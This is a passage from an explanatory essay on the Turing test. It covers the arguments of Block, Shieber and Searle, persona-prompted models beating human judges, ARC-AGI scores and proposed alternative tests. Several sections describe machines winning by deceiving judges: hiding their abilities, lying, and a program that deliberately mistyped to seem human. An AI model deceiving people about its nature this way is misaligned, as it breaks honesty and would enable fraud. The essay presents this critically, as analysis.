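A more compact version stores the conversations as a tree, with one reply for each remark the judge might type at that point in the conversation. If the judge could choose from only ten remarks at every turn, the tree would need 10 replies for one turn, 110 for two and about 11 billion for ten.

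Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and stored it. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant because the grandmasters chose the moves.

Block answered the objection that every machine owes its intelligence to its designers. He argued that a machine with its own means of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as ours is our own although our parents produced us. He also didn't require a machine to think as people do. He thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they could do everything we can but their minds worked differently. He wanted to exclude only processing that lacks a certain "richness", which he admitted he couldn't define exactly.

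The machine could not discuss events after its programmers finished, and judges in the bet may ask about the news. Block suggested that the programmers could make it imitate a Robinson Crusoe who had heard no news for 25 years. This is another persona that excuses ignorance, and a committee might well forbid it, but someone who has missed the news can still be intelligent.

Oppy and Dowe are less sure that the lookup machine has no intelligence, because it processes information and produces the right behavior. But a vending machine also processes information and gives the right response to each button. The lookup machine could be more intelligent than a vending machine only because its table is larger, which seems a poor reason.

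Another objection is that the full table would be too large to exist. Block's rough figures were 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour's conversation. These give 10^1,500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because if intelligence simply meant the capacity for sensible conversation, even an impractical machine with that capacity would be intelligent. He added that the laws of physics might permit the machine, because if matter can be divided without limit, a space the size of a human head could hold any amount of information.

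The logical possibility of such a machine is enough to show that passing the test neither defines intelligence nor proves it. But if nobody can build the machine, it will never take the test, so its logical possibility does much less to weaken the claim that passing is strong evidence of intelligence.

### Shieber's size argument

Shieber agrees that the lookup machine is possible in principle, but he argues that passing the test can rule it out, given only a very weak assumption about physics. He reasons first from a sample of conversations to a general capacity, and then from that capacity to the size of the machine.

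In the first step, he compares a test to throwing darts at random at a partly red board. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, red almost certainly covers more than half the board. Likewise, if a machine can respond sensibly in only half of all possible conversations, the chance that it does so in at least 75% of a random sample of *k* conversations is at most e^(−*k*/16). For 100 conversations, this is about 1 in 500.

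Shieber gives a chance of about 1 in 10 billion for 300 conversations, but his formula gives 1 in 140 million. The mistake doesn't affect his argument, because the formula is very cautious. The exact chance for 100 conversations is already about 1 in 3.5 million.

The bet provides a much smaller sample of nine interviews with the machine across three trials. A machine that can sustain half of all conversations would have a 9% chance of sustaining at least seven of the nine. Judges also don't choose their conversations at random. But each two-hour interview gives them many separate chances to catch the machine.

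The second step is to count the different things a judge might type. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character. Given the text so far, the next character is on average about as unpredictable as a coin toss. A judge who types 400 characters can therefore produce about 2^400, or 10^120, different inputs, and a lookup machine needs a stored reply for each.

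Shieber compares this number with the storage capacity of the universe. He supposes that we could store one bit in every cube 10^−35 meters across, the smallest scale that physics allows. All the space that could have affected us since the Big Bang would then hold about 10^184 bits, which he generously rounds up to 10^200. A more recent principle limits the information in a region by its surface area instead of its volume, which reduces the total to about 10^120 bits. This limit applies however finely matter can be divided, so Shieber rejects Block's suggestion that a head-sized machine could hold the table. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimates the total at 10^90 bits, leaving out storage that uses gravity.

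The table shows how much a judge must type before the possible inputs outnumber the bits available. It uses Shieber's figure of five bits per word and assumes the judge types 40 words a minute.

| Assumed capacity of the universe | Characters from the judge | Words | Typing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^90 bits | 299 | 60 | 1.5 minutes |
| 10^120 bits | 399 | 80 | 2 minutes |
| 10^200 bits | 664 | 133 | 3.3 minutes |
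| 10^1,200 bits | 3,986 | 797 | 20 minutes |

Shieber included the last figure to show that even an enormous error in the physics would hardly matter. He calculated that less than a minute of conversation would be enough for a capacity of 10^200, but he assumed speech at 200 words a minute and counted all of it as the judge's. A typed test takes longer, and the machine's replies take up some of the time. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges sent each candidate about four messages. To reach 400 characters, those messages would have had to average 100 each, so some of the games were probably too short for the argument to apply.

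The bet's interviews are easily long enough. A judge who types for half of the two hours produces 2,400 words, or about 12,000 characters. At one bit per character, that allows 2^12,000, or roughly 10^3,600, different inputs. Small talk may be much more predictable than the English that Shannon studied, but even a tenth of a bit per character would allow about 10^360.

### What kind of compression

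A machine that can respond sensibly to most of these inputs must therefore work out many of its replies instead of looking them up. Shieber concludes only that Block's counterexample fails if we accept his physical assumption, and leaves open whether another argument against the test succeeds. Oppy and Dowe similarly note that even if nobody can build a lookup machine, there may be other ways to imitate intelligence without having it.

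Block's point about the concept of intelligence also still holds. He reports that Dennett wanted to add to the definition that an intelligent system must not need explosively more resources as a conversation gets longer. Block replied, correctly, that this concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the machine. But the addition is less arbitrary than he suggested, since it rules out exactly what seems unintelligent about his machine: it has memorized everything it says.

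Language models do not work like Block's machine. At 16 bits each, the 405 billion parameters in the larger LLaMa model occupy about 6.5 × 10^12 bits. A lookup table of that size would run out after about 43 characters from the judge, or roughly nine words. The model must therefore compress what it has learned, and the question is what kind of compression it performs.

A table of the sums of all pairs of five-digit numbers has 8.1 billion entries. A programmer could replace it with the method children learn at school, which takes a few lines and works for numbers of any length. Or she could store a few million common sums and have the program estimate each of the others from the nearest stored one. Both programs are much smaller than the table and would do well if people asked only about common sums, but the estimating program would often be wrong about an unusual pair.

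A language model could use something like the school method for some subjects and something like the estimates for others. We cannot tell which from its size. A judge can find out more by asking for something unlikely to resemble the training text, such as the consequences of changing one rule in a familiar game. Researchers can also examine the model's internal workings, which the judges in the bet never see.

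Even a program that uses a general method might not be thinking. Block imagined a computer that predicts everything you would type by calculating the movements of all the particles in your body. Unlike the table, this program does not grow explosively with the length of the conversation, so Shieber's argument doesn't exclude it. Block suggested that it would only be calculating trajectories, not thinking, and was inclined to say the same of a machine that simulated your neurons. Kurzweil expected to win with a machine that reproduced the brain's methods, so this objection comes close to applying to his plan. But Block later told Shieber that these remarks had gone too far.

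### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's objection applies to every program, however it works. In *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980), he argues that a person could carry out all the steps of a program and still not understand what the program seems to understand. He imagines himself locked in a room while people outside pass him questions in Chinese. He knows no Chinese, but an English rule book tells him which symbols to send back. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of the conversation.

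Searle concluded that running a program is never enough to produce intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief can be about tomorrow's weather. He applied the argument to ELIZA and any other computer simulation of the mind, so how well or how long a program converses makes no difference. He left open the possibility of an artificial mind, but thought it would need causal powers equal to the brain's, which a program alone could not give it.

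The best-known answer is the systems reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* traces to AI researchers Searle presented his example to. They granted that the man doesn't understand Chinese but said that he is only part of a larger system, including the rules and the symbols, and that the whole system does understand it. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

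This answer is less decisive than it looks. The man couldn't say in English what the last joke was about, but if someone asked him in Chinese, he would follow the memorized rules and explain it perfectly. He seems to have two separate sets of abilities, and his ignorance as an English speaker doesn't prove that nothing else in him understands. Searle would say that the explanation is only more symbols, but that reply assumes that handling symbols can't produce understanding, which is what the example was supposed to show.

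Our intuitions about such cases are also unreliable. The philosopher William Lycan suggested imagining yourself shrunk to the size of a molecule inside someone's brain. You would see only molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that they could amount to anyone's experience. Block, who used examples like Searle's himself, accepted that Lycan's example changes our intuitions and thought that some systems run by people handling symbols would be intelligent.

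Even if Searle is right, his conclusion is about understanding, in the sense that words mean something to whoever uses them. Intelligence can also mean the ability to reason, explain and solve problems. If a patient asked Searle's Chinese room whether two medicines were safe to take together, a correct answer would be as useful whether or not anything in the room understood it. Kurzweil mostly meant ability, since he regarded the Turing test as a measure of performance and subjective experience as a separate matter.

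More conversation cannot settle the dispute about understanding, because Searle's room would produce equally good answers to further questions. But conversation can show what a machine is able to do. For example, a judge who doubts that a machine can plan a journey through three countries on a small budget can ask it to plan one and check the result.

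## Whether passing as human measures intelligence or likeness to people

Judges can learn from a conversation what a machine is able to do, but in the bet they vote on which candidates are human and rank all four by how human they seemed. A machine that planned a perfect journey through three countries in two seconds would show ability, but it would probably lose the judge's vote because no person could plan that fast.

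The test can therefore fail an intelligent machine because it is unlike a person, or pass a limited one because the judges rely on poor clues. The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* concludes that passing is good evidence of intelligence, while failing is not good evidence against it. This allows for intelligent machines that fail, but a pass is good evidence only if limited machines rarely pass.

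### The cost of being too able

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Hayes and Ford urged their field to give up the test as a goal. They said the test calls for "an artificial con artist", because a machine can win only by constantly watching the impression it makes, hiding its inhuman talents and lying well. One Loebner Prize winner sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford thought this trick was clever but not part of making machines intelligent.

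Hayes and Ford predicted that a truly humanlike program would be nearly useless, and later results support them. The 19-year-old persona, for example, would probably be little help with a tax return. In Jones and Bergen's tests, ignorance was one of the judges' better clues that a candidate was human, so knowledge counted against a candidate.

They compared the test to early attempts at flight, when inventors gave their machines beaks and flapping wings. This made sense while nobody knew which parts of a bird mattered. Progress came when engineers such as the Wright brothers worked on lift, stability and control separately, using any means that worked. Researchers discovered the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, by experimenting with artificial flyers before recognizing it in a gull's wing. An airplane would fail a Turing test for flight because it can't land on a branch, even though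 it can fly at Mach 3.

The comparison is better as advice about goals than as a forecast of how AI would progress. Language models acquired many of their abilities by learning to predict what people wrote, which is a kind of imitation. However, their developers were not trying to fool a judge, and later trained the models to be helpful assistants, which made them easier to recognize as machines.

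Hayes and Ford also objected that the game can register only complete success, and *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* makes the same objection. Experimenters have partly answered it by reporting win rates, which can show partial progress, such as a rise from 20% one year to 40% the next. But these scores don't reliably track ability. According to Communications of the ACM's *Beyond Turing*, judges in a 2023 test at the University of California San Diego took OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for a person in 14% of games and ELIZA in 27%. GPT-3.5 could summarize an article or write a short computer program, and ELIZA could do neither.

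### Passing because the judge misses something

When judges can't find a difference, either there is none or they haven't asked the right questions. Hayes and Ford illustrated this with Turing's game between a man and a woman. The linguist Robin Lakoff had found that American women used more color words than men, distinguishing crimson from scarlet where a man would say red. A judge who knows this will look for it, and a man who wants to win must learn those words. The standard for passing changes again whenever researchers discover another difference. The test was meant to avoid arguments about what intelligence is, but people still have to argue about which questions would reveal it.

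Zhao and colleagues used paired written answers to separate these two explanations. The questions came from Strange Stories, a psychological test with short scenes of deception, irony or misunderstanding, and asked what a character thinks or means. Each person judged one pair. Half of the judges had to find the human's answer and half the machine's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also judged the pairs that contained their own answers.

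The table gives each group's sensitivity, a measure of how well it could tell the answers apart. Guessing scores zero, and a negative score means the judges tended to pick the wrong answer.

| Judges | Machine answers by | Asked to find the machine | Asked to find the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

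For judges who don't favor the first or second answer, a score of 0.77 corresponds to about 65% correct and 0.27 to about 55%. People were therefore close to chance at picking out the human when the other answer came from GPT-5, but the human and GPT-5 answers still differed. A simple statistical model that was 98.3% accurate with GPT-4's answers did only slightly worse with GPT-5's, and GPT-5 was a much better judge than people were. People struggled mostly because they didn't notice or use the clues.

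One reason was that their clues were out of date. GPT-4's answers had been longer than people's, which gave it away. GPT-5's were about as long as people's, but many judges still treated length as a sign of a machine. Dense punctuation and a lack of typos were more useful signs, and frequent chatbot users relied on them more when looking for the machine. GPT-4, as a judge, tended to choose the longer answer whether it was looking for the machine or the human, which explains its negative score.

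The wording of the task also mattered. When shown one human answer and one machine answer, people did worse if asked to pick the human's than if asked to pick the machine's, even though identifying one identifies the other. Three-party tests usually ask for the human, so they may understate how well judges can tell the two apart. The committee for the bet would be wise to try out its instructions before the first session.

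Zhao and colleagues kept only correct answers, so both writers in each pair had shown that they understood the story. The judges couldn't identify the machine by its mistakes and had to rely on differences in manner. This makes the experiment a fairly direct test of likeness to people, with one narrow ability held equal. But it used single written answers, and nobody had told the models to pose as people, so its accuracy figures don't apply to a live conversation in which a model adopts a human persona.

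Preparing a machine for the test can make the second kind of error more likely. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Suppose two teams begin with equally capable models, and one spends six months improving its model's slang, typos and timing. That model will probably do better on the test, although it reasons no better than the other. A pass by a machine built to win the bet would therefore be weaker evidence of intelligence than a pass by an unprepared one, unless the judges spent their two hours on problems that slang doesn't help solve.

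### The judge's idea of a human

Jones and Bergen interpret the test as a measure of how well a candidate fits the judge's idea of a human, or departs from their idea of an AI. This would explain why GPT-4.5 beat real people. A judge who expects strangers online to be offhand and a little careless may decide that a model that types "idk lol" is the human, rather than a retired teacher who answers in complete sentences.

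Their reading also explains why judges now ask little about mathematics or chess. In 1950 lack of intelligence was probably a machine's biggest obstacle to seeming human, so Turing imagined questions that would expose it. Computers have since become very good at answering such questions, so judges look for personality and social ease instead.

Hayes and Ford claimed that half of all people would fail the Turing test. In a game between two real people, the judge has to call one of them the machine. If some people consistently seem more human than others, about half of all people will win fewer than half of their games, which is below the usual pass mark. Nobody would conclude that these people lack intelligence.

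If the test depends on the judge's expectations, its result can change while the machine stays the same. Some early users found ELIZA quite humanlike, but by the 1990s judges in the Loebner contest recognized programs as machines at the first hint of ELIZA's style. Brian Christian, who wrote about taking part in such a contest as one of the humans, expected the contest after a machine's first pass to be the one most worth watching, because people would have learned from their defeat. A machine that passes as human in 2026 may fail with the judges of 2029, even though it can still plan a journey as well as before.

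Judgments of intelligence also change over time. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports one man's view that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike in intelligence. Asking judges directly whether a system is intelligent, instead of using the Turing test, would therefore not provide a fixed standard unless the judges first agreed on which abilities they meant.

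Even if the test measures only likeness to people, it has practical value. Jones and Bergen point out that it shows whether a machine can take a person's place in a conversation without the other party noticing. Whether or not the machine understands the conversation, this matters to anyone worried about fraud or about companies replacing staff whose work consists of short chats.

### Open questions and fixed benchmarks

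The strongest argument for keeping the test is that a judge can invent a question on the spot, notice a weak answer and pursue it. Researchers usually measure AI systems with benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with known answers. A model may have seen those problems in training, or found a shortcut that works only on them. Jones and Bergen therefore recommend the Turing test as a complement to benchmarks.

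Melanie Mitchell, a professor of complexity at the Santa Fe Institute, told Communications of the ACM in 2024 that people had taken the test "too literally", because Turing meant it as a way to think about machine intelligence and not as a well-defined test. She also denied that language models had passed it. Jones and Bergen's later results do show a pass if that means reaching 50% in a short three-party test, but they don't resolve her main point, because a result under a precise set of rules can't show that those rules measure intelligence.

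In the same article, the AI researcher François Chollet objected that the test is about deceiving people. He defined intelligence as the ability to efficiently learn new skills for tasks unlike those a system has already seen. He thought training on many similar examples probably explained why GPT-4 passed the bar exam. Chollet and the test's defenders both worry about memorized answers, but they disagree about whether a conversation with a judge is a good way to test a machine on something new.

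Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. Mitchell's group made a version that tests whether a program has grasped a concept, such as one thing being on top of another, well enough to use it with other shapes and colors. In 2024 Chollet said the best programs solved about 30% of ARC's tasks and people about 80%. He also said language models had no ability to adapt.

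That description no longer fits the strongest models. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, explains that ARC-AGI-3, the current version, requires a model to explore unfamiliar games and work out their rules and goals without instructions. OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the standard software, according to the evaluator's September 2026 report, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% with the standard software. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describes a step change both in solving unfamiliar environments and in how efficiently the model learns to do so. Learning efficiently in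 unfamiliar environments is close to what Chollet meant by intelligence.

Astra's score rose to 99.9% with software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Like GPT-4.5's win rates with and without a persona, these scores measure a model together with the prompts or software people add to it. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and its co-founder Mike Knoop said evidence for this was still lacking.

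Astra's scores show that researchers can measure some kinds of ability without asking whether a machine seems human, but they don't show how human Astra seems. The strong models that failed without a persona were different models, as Astra came out after Jones and Bergen's tests. Their failures therefore don't show that Astra would be unconvincing as a person. It might pass without any help, since ChatGPT 5.2 could already write most of its own persona prompt for the Finnish test.

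Comparing GPT-4.5 with and without the persona prompt gives better evidence that intelligence and likeness to people are different things. The prompt doubled the model's win rate, but it was a page of advice about manner, with no lessons in reasoning, and could hardly have made the model twice as intelligent.

Intelligence and likeness to people are not independent, however. A model needs considerable skill with language to play a character at all, and ELIZA could not have followed the prompt to play one. Ability seems necessary to convince attentive judges, but beyond some level, which nobody has measured, more of it may help little unless the machine can also hide it.

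### What critics would use instead

Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind, wanted to test what a machine can do instead of what it can say. Shin (2023) reports in *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* that Suleyman proposed giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million. It would have to invent a product, plan an online business, find a manufacturer and sell the goods. Suleyman expected a machine to succeed within two years.

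His task tests planning much better than small talk does, but it also measures luck and business sense. Most intelligent people would fail it. A pass could also mislead, because anyone can run many copies of a program. If a mediocre program has a 2% chance of succeeding by luck, the chance that at least one of 100 independent copies succeeds is about 87%.

Communications of the ACM describes a proposal by Philip Johnson-Laird and Marco Ragni to treat the machine as a participant in a psychology experiment. They would ask it whether "Ann is intelligent" implies that Ann is intelligent or rich, or both. Logically it does, but most people reject the inference because nothing suggests that Ann is rich. If the machine also rejected it, it would then explain its reasoning, and researchers would check its code for components that work as human reasoning does. The test looks for likeness to people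 in reasoning rather than in conversation, including their departures from logic, so a machine that reasoned flawlessly would fail the first step.

Mitropolsky and colleagues removed humans from the game. In their version, machine A passes against machine B if B, acting as judge, can't reliably distinguish A's imitation of B from another copy of B. "Reliably" means correctly with a probability above 1/2 + ε, where ε is a small margin chosen in advance. The game needs no fixed questions, and it becomes harder as the machines improve.

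The models' overall scores roughly matched their benchmark rankings, but each score averages two skills, imitating and judging. GPT-5.4 was the best imitator, fooling the other models about 91% of the time, yet as a judge it was right only 55% of the time. Longer games helped only good judges. When Gemini imitated Claude Opus, Claude's accuracy as a judge rose from 40% after one exchange to 90% after three or more. Gemini fooled the small model Ministral 8B almost every time, regardless of the game's length.

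Likeness is a problem in this version too. Mitropolsky and colleagues imagine a machine B that begins by asking for a password known only to copies of B. Another machine, A, could be far more capable and still fail because it has never interacted with B. They suggest letting A question a copy of B beforehand, which solves the password problem. French's questions about invented cereals work rather like a password for people, since he thought that only someone who had lived as a human would know how to answer them.

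Some critics would stop looking for a single test of general intelligence. French (2012), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, argued that computers should interact with people rather than imitate them. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, proposed replacing the test with communities' judgments about which systems are intelligent. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement from a University of Cambridge research center, describes a proposal by José Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues to ask whether a system suits its role, whether working with it strengthens people's own abilities, and whether its use benefits society. A translation program could do well on all three counts even if it couldn't plan a journey. A machine with every human ability could still do badly on the second if the people who relied on it became worse at thinking for themselves.
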